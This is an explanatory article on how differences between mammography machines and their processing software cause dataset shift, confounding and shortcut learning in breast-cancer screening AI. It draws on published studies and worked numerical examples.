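# Mammography machines as a confounder in AI: how differences between manufacturers cause dataset shift and false accuracy

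## Screening mammography, AI scores and three ways a device can mislead

Screening mammography uses routine breast X-rays to find cancer early in women who have no symptoms. Specialists read the images, and companies now also sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read them. Most of these systems are neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers on past examinations until the output matches the known diagnosis as often as possible.

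Several manufacturers, including Hologic, GE, Siemens and Philips, make mammography machines. For AI, a device is a machine model together with the version of its image-processing software, so one manufacturer has many devices, and a software update can turn one device into another. Each device leaves traces in its images, called a device signature, that a neural network can detect. If cancer was more common among women examined on one device than among those examined on another, an AI can look accurate because it uses the device signature to predict cancer. An AI that works well on the devices in its training data may also rank women poorly on a device that was not in that data, or flag far too many or too few of them.

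### From four images to one decision

A standard screening examination produces two images of each breast, one from above and one at an oblique angle from the side. Almost all of the women screened are healthy, and programmes normally find between 5 and 10 cancers per 1,000. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) analysed the examinations of 115,973 women at five UK services, which recalled 4.0% of them for more tests and found 8.03 cancers per 1,000. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.1% recalled and 5.07 cancers per 1,000 in a Swiss programme. In most countries outside the United States, two people read each examination and a panel settles disagreements. Some cancers still go undetected at screening and are found before the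 next appointment; radiologists call these interval cancers.

An AI has to turn four images into a single answer. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) used a network that scored each image separately. They averaged the image scores for each breast and took the higher average as the score for the whole examination, which makes sense because cancer in one breast is enough reason to call a woman back. Commercial products may work differently internally, but their output is similar. iCAD's ProFound AI, which Blum and colleagues tested, gives every examination a case score from 0 to 100 and flags those that score at or above a threshold.

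A score of 40 does not usually mean a 40% chance of cancer. ProFound's case score expresses the algorithm's certainty relative to an internal database of examinations. Kelly and colleagues tested a system from Google and found that its output was not perfectly calibrated as a probability of disease. A score is therefore of little use until someone sets a threshold, and that choice is partly a matter of policy. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also sends more healthy women for unnecessary tests.

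### The basic measures

The counts below are invented. They describe 1,000 women, 8 of whom have cancer, and an AI with a fixed threshold. The first column of figures shows results from a device that is well represented in the AI's training data. The other two show what would happen if the same women had been screened on a device whose images raise, or lower, every score by 10 points.

| | Familiar device | All scores 10 points higher | All scores 10 points lower |
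|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, flagged | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Cancer, not flagged | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| No cancer, flagged | 54 | 110 | 20 |
| No cancer, not flagged | 938 | 882 | 972 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Specificity | 94.6% | 88.9% | 98.0% |
| Recall rate | 6.0% | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Cancer detection rate, per 1,000 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the AI flags, which on the familiar device is 6 of 8. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag, here 938 of 992. The recall rate is the share of all women called back or, for an AI working on its own, the share who would be called back based on its flags, here 60 of 1,000. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 examinations.

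The last two measures depend on prevalence, the share of examinations in which there is cancer. Writing *p* for prevalence,

recall rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

With *p* at 0.008, the first term contributes 0.6 percentage points and the second contributes 5.4. Nine in ten of the flagged women are healthy, so the recall rate depends almost entirely on specificity. A small drop in specificity can therefore be a large change for a clinic. Between the first and second columns, specificity falls by less than six points, but the number of healthy women flagged doubles.

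Sensitivity depends on which cancers the researchers count. Kelly and colleagues followed the women for 39 months and included cancers that appeared between screens or at the next one, which gave the AI a sensitivity of 0.541. When they counted only the cancers that the original screening had found, the same system's sensitivity on examinations from the same services was 0.913. A gap that large between two publications may therefore have nothing to do with the AI or the mammography machine.

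### Why a good ranking can go with a bad threshold

Unlike the measures so far, the area under the curve (AUC) does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy women flagged, at every possible threshold. Equivalently, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-cancer, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

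In the table there are 8 women with cancer and 992 without, which makes 8 × 992 = 7,936 possible pairs. Suppose the woman with cancer has the higher score in 7,618 of them. The AUC is then 7,618 / 7,936, or 0.96. Nothing in this calculation uses the size of a score. Add 10 points to everyone, or double every score, and each woman keeps her place in the queue, so the AUC stays exactly where it was. The threshold stays where it was too, and that is the problem, because the scores have moved past it. (The example assumes that no score runs into the end of the scale, which would create ties.)

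Something similar happened when Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at two London services without letting it influence care, using a threshold set on older examinations. The AUC, measured breast by breast, was 0.98 in both the old and new data. But the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. New machines were probably only part of the reason, since the mix of women and the habits of the human readers had also changed. The new data included only 73 cancers, so its AUC is a fairly rough estimate. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) warns more generally that new scanner hardware or an update to the image-processing software can shift clinically important measures even when a model's AUC holds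 up.

Adding the same number of points to every score leaves the AUC unchanged, but adding points to only some scores can change it. Suppose half the women are examined on a device that adds 10 points and half on a device that adds none. The order of scores within each device stays the same, so the within-device AUC, which compares only examinations from the same device, does too. The pooled AUC, which compares examinations regardless of device, can change because some pairs now include one woman with the extra 10 points and one without.

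### Dataset shift, confounding and shortcuts

AI developers normally divide their data into three sets. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, explain that the training set is used to fit the model, the validation set to monitor progress during training, and the test set, held back until the end, to measure performance on examinations the model has not seen. All three usually come from the same hospitals and machines. Developers hope that the test result will carry over to new patients. Castro and colleagues note that it often does not, because the new data have different characteristics, and that the failure is hard to observe because nobody supplies the correct answers in clinical use.

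Such a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on is called dataset shift. It has several kinds, which can look alike from outside. In acquisition shift, the images are made differently. *RadEdit* (2023) lists the manufacturer, hardware, software and imaging protocol as sources. In population shift, the patients differ, for instance in age. In prevalence shift, the share of patients with the disease changes. Castro and colleagues give the example of a brain-tumour model whose developers used a high-resolution research scanner and mostly older patients. Using that model in an ordinary hospital with weaker scanners would involve both acquisition shift and population shift.

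Confounding, by contrast, can occur within a single dataset. Two things are confounded when a common cause links them although neither affects the other. Suppose a hospital sends women with a lump to a clinic with a new machine and screens everyone else on an old one. The lump determines which machine is used and also makes cancer more likely. The hospital's records will therefore show a higher rate of cancer among women imaged on the new machine, although the machine did not cause the cancer and the cancer did not affect the machine. Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) write in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* that confounding by acquisition device and hospital site is common in medical imaging data.

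A model that trains on such records may learn a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of disease and may fail elsewhere. Tsue and colleagues trained a network on mammograms from which they had removed the whole breast, leaving only the small printed markers that show the side and view. On examinations from a US hospital, the network still predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.691. Cancer was about twice as prevalent there in images without markers as in images with them (2.6% against 1.2%), and the network had learned to use this difference. On UK examinations, where the difference in prevalence was slight, the same network had an AUC of 0.542, which is close to guessing.

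Confounding in the data is distinct from a shortcut in the model. Tsue and colleagues make the same distinction with the terms "dataset bias", where cancer is more common at one value of an attribute than at another, and "model bias", where the model gives higher scores to images with that value. Either can occur without the other. A model trained on confounded data can still rely on the tumour if the tumour is easier to learn. A model can also give higher scores to images from one device for reasons unrelated to cancer in its training data, such as stronger contrast.

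### Three faults that look alike

Discussions of AI and mammography devices often confuse three problems: the model has learned a shortcut, the test set is confounded, or the device is unfamiliar to the model.

A model that has learned a shortcut gives an image a higher score because it carries the signature of a device, or of some other source, that was associated with cancer during training. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely example. The researchers added cancers from two outside collections to the training data of a Canadian screening model and took all the healthy examinations from Canada. The model's AUC on Canadian women fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. Every outside examination in the training data was labelled as cancer, and a separate test showed that an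 image's origin could be identified almost perfectly from the network's features. However, the outside cancers were also of a different kind, and some of the images were scans of old film, so the model may simply have learned from poor examples.

That uncertainty is typical, because showing that a network can recognise the device does not establish that its cancer score depends on the device. Testing the model on data in which device and diagnosis are unrelated gives better evidence, since a model that relies on the device should lose accuracy. If it does, the training can be changed, for instance by drawing cancers and healthy examinations in equal proportions from every device.

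A confounded test set is a measurement fault that can distort the result even for a model that learned no shortcut. Suppose a model never saw device B in training but happens to score its images slightly high. If most of the cancers in the test set come from B, many cancer images will outscore healthy ones because of the device, and the pooled AUC will overstate the model's accuracy. If B had supplied mostly images of healthy women, the same bias would have lowered the AUC. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) shows how strong the link between diagnosis and the way an image was produced can be. A classifier given only the dimensions of the image files in a public mammography dataset separated suspicious from normal examinations with an average AUC of 0.979. Whether the machines or a later export step caused the difference, an accuracy figure from that dataset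 is very weak evidence that a model can detect cancer.

Evaluators can find this fault without access to the model's internal workings by counting the cancers for each device and computing the AUC within each device as well as across all devices combined. Retraining the model will not help because the fault is in the test, which needs a different analysis or different data.

An unfamiliar device can cause two kinds of problem even when device and diagnosis are unrelated. The scores may shift while the ranking stays the same, as in the table. Recalibration, which means changing the threshold or rescaling the scores, may then be enough. Or the ranking itself may get worse, so that the scores separate women with cancer from women without it less well, and no change of threshold can fix that. Blum and colleagues found signs of this second, more serious problem on a Philips device, where the AI's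 sensitivity was only 77.1% even with a threshold chosen for that device, against 87.8% on a Siemens device and 90.5% on a GE one. The Philips figure rests on 35 cancers, and its confidence interval runs from 59.9% to 89.6%, so the true gap could be small or very large. Telling the two problems apart requires examinations with known outcomes from that device. If the ranking has worsened, the options are to retrain the model on images from the device or to stop using the model on it.

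Toufah and colleagues summarise a study of hip X-rays in which a network identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00. Another network predicted fractures from the same kind of image, but its performance fell to chance when the researchers tested it on patients among whom fracture risk was balanced across personal and hospital factors. An ordinary test set comes from the same hospital records as the training set and contains the same confounding, so a model that relies on that confounding can still score well.

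The right correction for dataset shift depends on its cause. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that corrections for acquisition shift can work well when the scanner has changed but fail when disease prevalence has. Suppose the recall rate jumps in the month a clinic installs a new machine. Raising the threshold is sensible if the machine has pushed the scores up, but if more of that month's women have cancer, a higher threshold will miss some of them.

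## How a machine leaves its signature in the image

If two mammography machines X-ray the same breast, they produce different files. Part of the difference comes from the X-ray beam and the detector, and more comes from the manufacturer's software and the file format. A neural network receives only the finished file and has no direct way to tell which features came from the breast and which from the machine.

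### The X-ray beam

Inside the X-ray tube, electrons strike a metal target, which gives off X-rays. A thin metal filter then removes part of the beam. The target metal, the filter metal and the tube voltage determine the energies of the X-rays that reach the breast. On a Siemens Mammomat Inspiration, for example, the target can be tungsten or molybdenum and the filter can be rhodium or molybdenum.

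Kilim, Olar and colleagues (2022), in *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift*, write out the physics as an equation. Slightly simplified, the signal in one pixel is

signal = ∫ *S*(*E*) × exp(−∫ *μ*(*E*, *r*) d*r*) d*E* + noise.

Here *S*(*E*) is the strength of the beam at energy *E*, and *μ*(*E*, *r*) is how strongly the tissue at depth *r* weakens X-rays of that energy. The inner integral adds up the weakening along the path through the breast. The breast determines *μ*, while the machine determines *S*(*E*) and much of the noise.

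Because *μ* depends on energy, a different beam changes the contrast between tissues as well as the overall brightness. Suppose, with invented figures, that *μ* is 0.08 per millimetre for a lump 10 millimetres thick and 0.05 for the fat beside it. The lump then lets through 74% as much radiation as an equal thickness of fat, since exp(−0.3) ≈ 0.74. With a higher-energy beam, the two values might be 0.05 and 0.03. The lump would then let through 82% as much and stand out less.

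The exposure, measured in milliampere-seconds (mAs), sets the number of X-ray photons. Photons arrive at random, so an image made with fewer of them looks grainier. This grain, or noise, falls relative to the signal with the square root of the number of photons. Machines normally choose the exposure automatically, but on some, clinics can have the target changed. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) found Siemens machines in the UK running at 80% to 150% of the standard dose, with only about a third at 100%. All else being equal, an image at 150% has about 18% less relative noise than one at 100%.

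The parts around the breast also affect the image. A paddle flattens the breast, and most machines have a grid that blocks scattered X-rays before they reach the detector. Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, note that a curved paddle spreads the tissue differently from a flat one, and that the support of a small paddle can appear in the image.

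### The detector and the raw image

Hologic and Siemens detectors use amorphous selenium and have pixels 70 micrometres wide, whereas GE detectors use caesium iodide and have pixels 100 micrometres wide, according to *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025). Selenium turns X-rays directly into electric charge. Caesium iodide turns them into light first, and the light spreads slightly before sensors pick it up, which softens fine detail and changes the texture of the noise. A speck of calcium 0.2 millimetres across spans about three pixels on a Hologic or Siemens detector and two on a GE detector.

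The Philips MicroDose counts X-ray photons one at a time instead of measuring the total charge they leave, which keeps most electronic noise out of the image. The AI tested by Blum and colleagues did worst on this type of machine. They list the detector, the radiation dose and the pixel size among the possible reasons, but suspect the AI had too little training on images from the device.

The machine then corrects for known faults in the detector. It fills in defective pixels, evens out differences in sensitivity across its surface and sometimes straightens geometric distortions. The result is the raw image. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, labels it "for processing".

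### The manufacturer's processing

A raw image contains far more shades of grey than a person can distinguish. The manufacturer's software therefore compresses the range and adjusts the contrast in each part of the breast, and it may sharpen edges or smooth out noise. Radiologists read the output, which DICOM labels "for presentation". The methods are proprietary, and the resulting images look different from one manufacturer to another. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* shows sample images from four manufacturers and ranks them from the sharpest emphasis to the softest: Hologic, GE, IMS Giotto and Siemens.

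These choices can alter the features that matter for diagnosis. A tumour tends to have a fuzzy or spiky edge and a cyst a sharp one, and Goldring and colleagues warn that sharpening or blurring can make the two look more alike. Processing also affects human readers. Diagnostic Imaging's *Consider Image Processing Type in Mammography When Detecting Cancers* (2014) describes a study with 270 pairs of breast images in which the type of processing significantly affected the detection of calcification clusters.

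Mackenzie and colleagues counted the versions in use by collecting file headers, which record how each image was made, from 498 UK machines between January 2023 and February 2024.

| Machine model | Machines | Software versions | Processing versions or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm Amulet | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| GE Essential | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| GE Pristina | 116 | 4 | 3 |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 126 | 7 | 4 |
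| Hologic 3Dimensions | 155 | 4 | 5 |
| Siemens Inspiration | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| Siemens Revelation | 32 | 2 | 6 |

Even the machine model and software version together do not fully determine how an image looks. Two Siemens Inspirations in the audit ran the same software version, but one had processing settings named after its own screening unit, and their images of the same test object differed visibly in contrast. A developer who wants to sort images by processing first has to find the settings. Each manufacturer stores them in a different place in the image header, often as an unexplained string of letters and numbers.

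Software updates add variation over time. One physics department tested 26 Hologic machines between 2011 and 2024 and found two to six software versions in use at any one time. After one Hologic update, an AI in Scotland flagged far more women. The release notes for that update list a higher dose for breasts up to 50 millimetres thick and an optional change that reduces the white line at the skin.

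Training data can easily lag behind the machines in use. Goldring and colleagues examined a sample of about 40,000 women screened between 2016 and 2022, drawn from OPTIMAM, a large UK research database. More than half of the examinations came from the Lorad Selenia, an older Hologic model that is not among the 498 machines in the audit.

### Why most archives hold only the processed image

Radiologists need the processed image, and storing the raw one as well costs money. Hickman and colleagues give this as the reason the English screening programme does not routinely keep raw images. Mackenzie and colleagues explain that companies build their AI for processed images largely because those are the ones they can obtain in large numbers.

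Without the raw file, nobody can run an old exposure through new software to see how an update would affect an AI's scores. Nobody can reliably undo the processing either, because smoothing and compressing the greys discard information. Hickman and colleagues found that their networks for estimating breast density transferred less well from Hologic to GE than from Hologic to Siemens. The detectors could explain this, since Hologic and Siemens both use selenium, but the processing could equally be the cause. With only processed images, they could not tell which was responsible.

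Mackenzie and colleagues see a strong argument for training AI on raw images, which should hold more information and change less from one update to the next. Clinics would have to start saving the raw images and sending them to the AI, while radiologists kept reading the processed ones. Using raw images would remove the variation from proprietary processing, but the effects of the beam, the dose and the detector would remain.

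### The file itself

Some of the signature comes from how the image is stored, not from how the breast looks. Mammography files often use 12 bits per pixel, which allows 4,096 shades of grey, or 14 bits, which allows 16,384. Many researchers convert them to 8-bit images with 256 shades. This merges every 16 neighbouring shades of a 12-bit file into one, and every 64 of a 14-bit file, so subtle differences in tissue may be kept in images from one device and lost in images from another.

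A file may also include a look-up table that sets how brightly the viewing software displays each stored value. A researcher who applies the table to one manufacturer's images but not to another's adds a difference that no radiologist would see on screen. Image dimensions and the letters that mark side and view also vary. Either can become a shortcut, as Toufah and colleagues found with dimensions and Tsue and colleagues found with the letters.

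### What preprocessing removes and what it leaves

Developers usually try to even out such differences before an image reaches the network. A common routine crops the image to the breast, resizes it and scales its pixel values to run from 0 to 1.

Cropping removes the empty background and any markers printed there. It leaves everything inside the breast outline, including the skin edge, which some software updates alter.

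Resizing gives all images the same dimensions and averages out some of the noise, but by different amounts for different devices. A strip of breast 70 millimetres long covers 1,000 pixels if each is 70 micrometres wide and 700 if each is 100 micrometres wide. If a developer shrinks both to 500 pixels, each new pixel averages 2 old ones along the strip in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Resizing also leaves any blur that is wider than the new pixels. If the developer stretches every cropped breast to the same number of pixels, a tumour of a given size looks larger in a small breast than in a large one. Resizing to a fixed number of millimetres per pixel avoids this.

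Scaling to 0–1 replaces each pixel value *x* with

(*x* − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest values in that image. Suppose a second device produces *ax* + *b* wherever the first produces *x*, with *a* greater than zero. The *b* cancels in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and the *a* then cancels between them, so the scaled images are identical. Scaling therefore removes any difference that amounts to a uniform change in brightness and contrast.

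Manufacturers' processing is seldom that simple. If three tissues have scaled values of 0.2 for fat, 0.5 for gland and 0.6 for a tumour, and another device's software squares every value, the results are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.36. The gap between fat and gland shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21, while the gap between gland and tumour grows from 0.10 to 0.11. Scaling the image to the range 0 to 1 again changes nothing, because squaring leaves 0 and 1 the same. Developers could correct a single curve like this if they knew it. But sharpening and local contrast adjustment change each pixel according to its neighbours, so no single curve for the whole image can reverse them.

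The order of cropping and scaling matters too. If a view marker has the value 4,095 and the brightest tissue only 3,000, scaling before cropping leaves the tissue with a top value of 0.73. In an image without a marker, the same tissue would reach 1. The marker therefore makes the whole breast darker, and cropping it out afterwards doesn't correct this.

Another common method, z-score normalisation, subtracts the average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. It too can only undo uniform changes. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, applied it to seven public collections of CT, MRI and chest X-ray images. The average AUC still fell in 10 of 13 comparisons when they tested a network on scanners from a manufacturer outside its training data. For chest X-rays, it fell from 0.917 to 0.801 in one direction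 and from 0.898 to 0.880 in the other. Patients may also have differed between scanners, which could explain part of the drop.

### An early study of imaging parameters in mammography

Kilim and colleagues studied how much the physical settings of a mammography machine affect a network. They used 35,090 images from three Hungarian hospitals. Two had GE machines of the same model but with different software versions, and the third had a Siemens machine. Each image came with 12 recorded parameters, such as exposure time, dose, detector temperature, breast thickness and compression force. The researchers relied on the variation already in the hospitals' records and did not change any settings themselves. Publishers of open datasets commonly delete such records.

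The network had to decide whether a woman was under or over 58. Age is on record, so wrong labels could not explain a failure, as they might in cancer detection. The researchers trained the network on 1,000 images per age group from one GE hospital and tested it there and at the other two hospitals. To compare the imaging conditions, they condensed the 12 parameters into two numbers and measured how far each test group lay from the training images.

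Accuracy was 5–10% lower on images from other hospitals, and it fell further as the distance between the sets of images grew. The same pattern appeared within the Siemens hospital, where the researchers had chosen three groups of images for their different distances. Images from a single hospital or manufacturer can therefore vary a good deal.

The researchers in this study preprocessed the images more thoroughly than usual. They removed all markers, evened out the contrast patch by patch, shrank each image from about 3,000 × 4,000 pixels to 244 × 244, and rescaled the pixel values. Each new pixel replaced roughly 200 old ones. Afterwards, the average distribution of greys looked similar across hospitals, but the drop in accuracy remained. The shrinking must have erased most of the pixel-level noise, so coarser differences probably caused the drop.

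Kilim and colleagues attribute the drop almost entirely to the imaging parameters, which is a stronger claim than their study design supports. Breast thickness and compression force depend on the woman as well as the machine. Thinner breasts also tend to contain more glandular tissue, which is one of the main clues to age in a mammogram. When the researchers used a separate model to predict age group from the parameters alone, it was only 56.75% accurate, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But age may still have been harder to judge from the mammograms of some groups of women. The manufacturers' processing, which was not among the 12 parameters, may also have contributed to the drop. The study is good evidence that imaging conditions matter, but it cannot show how large their effect on cancer detection is.

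### Imaging the same object twice

Comparing two images of the same breast under different conditions would avoid most of these problems, because a consistent difference in the AI's score must then come from the device. Researchers cannot easily make such pairs with women, because a second X-ray means more radiation. Instead, they can process one raw image in two ways, or image a phantom, an object that imitates a breast, on several devices.

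Pairs of images that show the same object under different processing are scarce. Mackenzie and colleagues include one from a Fujifilm Amulet, which imaged the same phantom before and after a change in its software and processing settings. The exposures were almost the same, at 28 kilovolts and 95 mAs the first time and 29 kilovolts and 93 mAs five months later, but the second image had visibly higher contrast. The phantom only loosely resembles a breast, so the processing may act differently on real tissue. The researchers did not run an AI on either image.

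In *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) placed an artificial tumour about 16 millimetres wide in a lifelike phantom and imaged it on one Siemens Inspiration. They took five images at each combination of four voltages, six exposure levels and three target and filter pairs, for a total of 360. They kept the processing the same throughout. Transpara, a commercial AI, then scored the tumour from 1 to 100.

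Scores generally rose with voltage and exposure, but the size of the increase depended on the target and filter, and with some combinations the scores levelled off at higher doses. At the lowest exposures the AI sometimes missed the tumour. More surprisingly, scores also varied between exposures with identical settings. At the settings typical of clinical use, the five scores for the same tumour ranged from 33 to 56, and at about half that exposure they ranged from 36 to 63. The researchers do not know whether the AI or something in their set-up caused the spread.

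A spread that wide makes it hard to learn much from a single pair of images. The five scores at the usual settings had a standard deviation of 9 points. If a second device had the same spread, the difference between two averages of five would have a standard error of about 5.7 points, so even a real shift of 10 points could be mistaken for chance variation. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take around 40 exposures on each device.

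Alström and colleagues know of only one earlier study of AI scores at different exposure settings, a pilot by their own group. *AI lesion risk score at different exposure settings* (Tingberg, Dahlblom and colleagues, 2024) found the phantom and its lesion realistic enough for an AI to analyse. Alström and colleagues' later experiment tested one machine and one AI and did not vary the image processing, so it cannot show how much scores differ between manufacturers or change after a software update. Mackenzie and colleagues plan to study the effect of software versions and image appearance on AI scores next. The most direct test would process the same raw images with several versions of the software, but most programmes have not kept the raw files, and the software belongs to the manufacturers.

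## How device and diagnosis become linked in a dataset

A device signature helps a network predict the diagnosis only when the cancer rate differs between devices. To measure how much it can help, one can rank every examination by the cancer rate of its device and compute the AUC of that ranking. This requires only the counts of cancers and healthy examinations for each device, not the images. The device-only AUC is 0.5 if all devices have the same cancer rate and 1 if no device produced both cancers and healthy examinations.

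### The causal diagram

The link between device and diagnosis comes from the site, which here can mean a hospital, a screening van, a calendar year or a downloaded collection. The site determines both the device and the case mix, meaning which women attend and how many of them have cancer. The device affects the image, and the case mix affects the label. The site therefore confounds device and label, although neither directly affects the other. The cancer itself also affects the image, and this is the only one of these effects that developers want a network to use.

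Sites create a link between device and diagnosis only when they differ in both their devices and their case mix. If all sites used the same devices in the same proportions, the device would not help identify the site, and if all sites had the same case mix, the site would not help predict the label. Researchers cannot change which machines a hospital bought years ago, so they usually have to adjust the case mix by choosing how many cancers and how many healthy examinations to take from each site.

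### Cancers from one place, healthy women from another

Researchers who collect cancers at one hospital and healthy examinations at another themselves make case mix depend on site. This problem appeared earlier in chest X-ray research. Tsue and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which pneumonia models could identify the hospital and department, and a 2021 study in which COVID-19 models identified the data source because positive and negative images came from different datasets.

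A Spanish mammography dataset shows how easily device and diagnosis can become linked. For *Analysis of Potential Biases on Mammography Datasets for Deep Learning Model Development*, Zufiria, López-Linares and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,727 examinations from the Galician health service, deliberately including every available manufacturer. The negatives came from women whom radiologists had cleared, and the positives from women whom radiologists had sent for further tests after seeing a sign of cancer, so "positive" here means suspected rather than confirmed cancer.

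| Manufacturer | Negative | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 277 | 262 | 49% |
| Hologic | 263 | 197 | 43% |
| Siemens | 270 | 187 | 41% |
| Philips | 271 | 0 | 0% |

The file headers suggested that the negatives came from hospitals with a screening programme and the positives from diagnostic departments. A network trained on this collection had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out examinations from the same collection. The researchers then obtained new examinations from screening units only, balancing devices between positives and negatives and fixing the age range. On a test set from this new collection, the network had an AUC of 0.501 and flagged only 2 of the 31 positives. This would be expected if the network had learned to treat any examination from a screening unit as healthy.

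The network cannot have relied on manufacturer alone, because ranking the original examinations by manufacturer gives an AUC of only about 0.65, mostly because Philips has no positives. The headers showed that the mix of individual machines also differed between positives and negatives, even for manufacturers whose totals look balanced, as did hospital and age. The new collection changed all of these at once, so the fall from 0.997 to 0.501 shows that the network had learned the wrong thing, but not how much of that was due to the device.

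### Vans, clinics, equipment changes and age

Ordinary care can create the link without any mistake in data collection. Many women are screened in vans. The British Columbia cohort in *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms* came from seven sites, two of them mobile clinics. A woman whose screening image looks suspicious then goes to an assessment clinic for diagnostic images, possibly on a different machine. In the US data of Tsue and colleagues, 10.2% of diagnostic examinations showed cancer, against 0.9% of screening examinations. If a dataset contains both kinds of examination and the clinic's machine differs from the van's, the clinic's device signature becomes a strong sign of cancer. This link between site and case mix reflects how the health service works, but it does not help identify which woman in the van has a tumour.

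Dates can have the same effect as hospitals, because clinics replace their machines. If a researcher takes cancers from the years before a replacement and healthy examinations from the years after, the year determines both the device and the label. *Mammographic density and structural features can individually and jointly contribute*, a study of cancer risk in Copenhagen, avoided this by taking all its examinations from 2007, the last year in which the programme used film. It matched each woman who later developed cancer to two women born in the same year. If the comparison women had come from 2008, a network could have separated the groups by distinguishing film from digital images.

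Labelling rules can also tie the label to the year, even when a researcher tries to include every examination. Tsue and colleagues counted an examination as cancer if a biopsy confirmed one within 12 months, but as non-cancer only after two years of follow-up without cancer. They left out examinations that met neither condition. This rule keeps missed cancers out of the healthy group, but it can inflate the proportion of cancers among the most recent examinations. Suppose a new machine images 1,000 women shortly before data collection ends, and 8 of them have cancer. If only 300 of the 992 healthy women have complete follow-up, the dataset will contain 8 cancers among 308 examinations, an apparent prevalence of 2.6% when the true figure is 0.8%. This might partly explain why cancer was more common on the newer of two Hologic models in Tsue and colleagues' US data (1.2% against 0.3%), although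 that is a guess.

Sites may also serve women of different ages. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) built a dataset for a public AI competition from two sources, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and BreastScreen Victoria in Australia. Trivedi, Vazirabad and colleagues report in *Open-Source Dataset for the RSNA Screening Mammography Cancer Detection Challenge* that screening typically starts at 40 in Atlanta and at 50 in Victoria. A quarter of the women were 48 or younger in Atlanta and 54 or younger in Victoria. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, found that the share of images with cancer in the competition's training data rose from 0.90% for women in their forties to 4.97% for those aged 80 or over. Without some correction, images from machines at a site with older women will therefore show cancer more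 often.

Breast density, the proportion of glandular tissue, can act in the same way, but the evidence in these datasets is less consistent. In EMBED, a large collection from Emory that includes diagnostic examinations, Kundu and colleagues found that the share of images radiologists judged suspicious or malignant rose from 2.07% in the least dense breasts to 5.48% in the densest. The competition data showed no steady rise with density.

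A network that uses the device as a proxy for age has learned a partly valid association, since breast cancer is more common in older women. But the proxy works only as long as older women keep going to the same machines.

### What the public datasets contain

Cancers are scarce in screening data, so developers often add cancer cases from other sources. For example, Kundu and colleagues report that the developer of the model that won the RSNA competition trained it on the competition data and outside collections including VinDr-Mammo, Mini-DDSM and CMMD. The main public datasets differ in equipment and case mix.

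| Dataset | Country | Equipment | Size | Case mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBIS-DDSM | US | Film, scanned on four digitisers | 1,644 cases | Benign and malignant lesions confirmed by biopsy; no healthy women |
| INbreast | Portugal | Siemens | 115 examinations | Normal and suspicious |
| CMMD | China | GE Senographe DS | 1,775 patients | Benign and malignant lesions confirmed by biopsy; no healthy women |
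| VinDr-Mammo | Vietnam | Digital | 5,000 examinations | Radiologists' assessments and marked lesions |
| EMBED, public part | US | 88% Hologic Selenia Dimensions; the rest older Hologic and various GE models | 20,128 people | Screening and diagnostic; 3.4% of images positive |
| RSNA | US, Australia | Hologic, GE and Fujifilm in the US; not given for Australia | 19,418 examinations | Screening; enriched to 4% cancer |
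| NLBSD | Canada | GE Senographe Essential | 5,997 examinations | Screening; 2.5% cancer |

*MammoDG* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the equipment used for CBIS-DDSM, INbreast and CMMD. *Attention-Based Deep Learning System for Classification of Breast Lesions* dates the CMMD images to 2012–2016. The EMBED figures come from Kundu and colleagues, who kept only standard two-dimensional views. The RSNA set leaves out interval cancers (Andriole, Ball and colleagues, 2025, *RSNA Mammography Breast Cancer Detection (RSNA-SMBC) Dataset*).

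*Full Field Digital Mammography Dataset from a Population Screening Program* (Kendall, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues, 2024) describes NLBSD, a dataset from the Newfoundland and Labrador screening programme. *TRUST* (2026) adds that the GE machines dated from 2008 to 2010 and that 149 of the 5,997 examinations were positive for cancer. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues give the prevalence as 1.29%, but these counts work out to 2.5%.

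CBIS-DDSM and CMMD cause the most trouble because they contain no examinations of healthy women. A developer who adds them cannot break the link between device and diagnosis by taking the same ratio of cancers to healthy examinations from every source.

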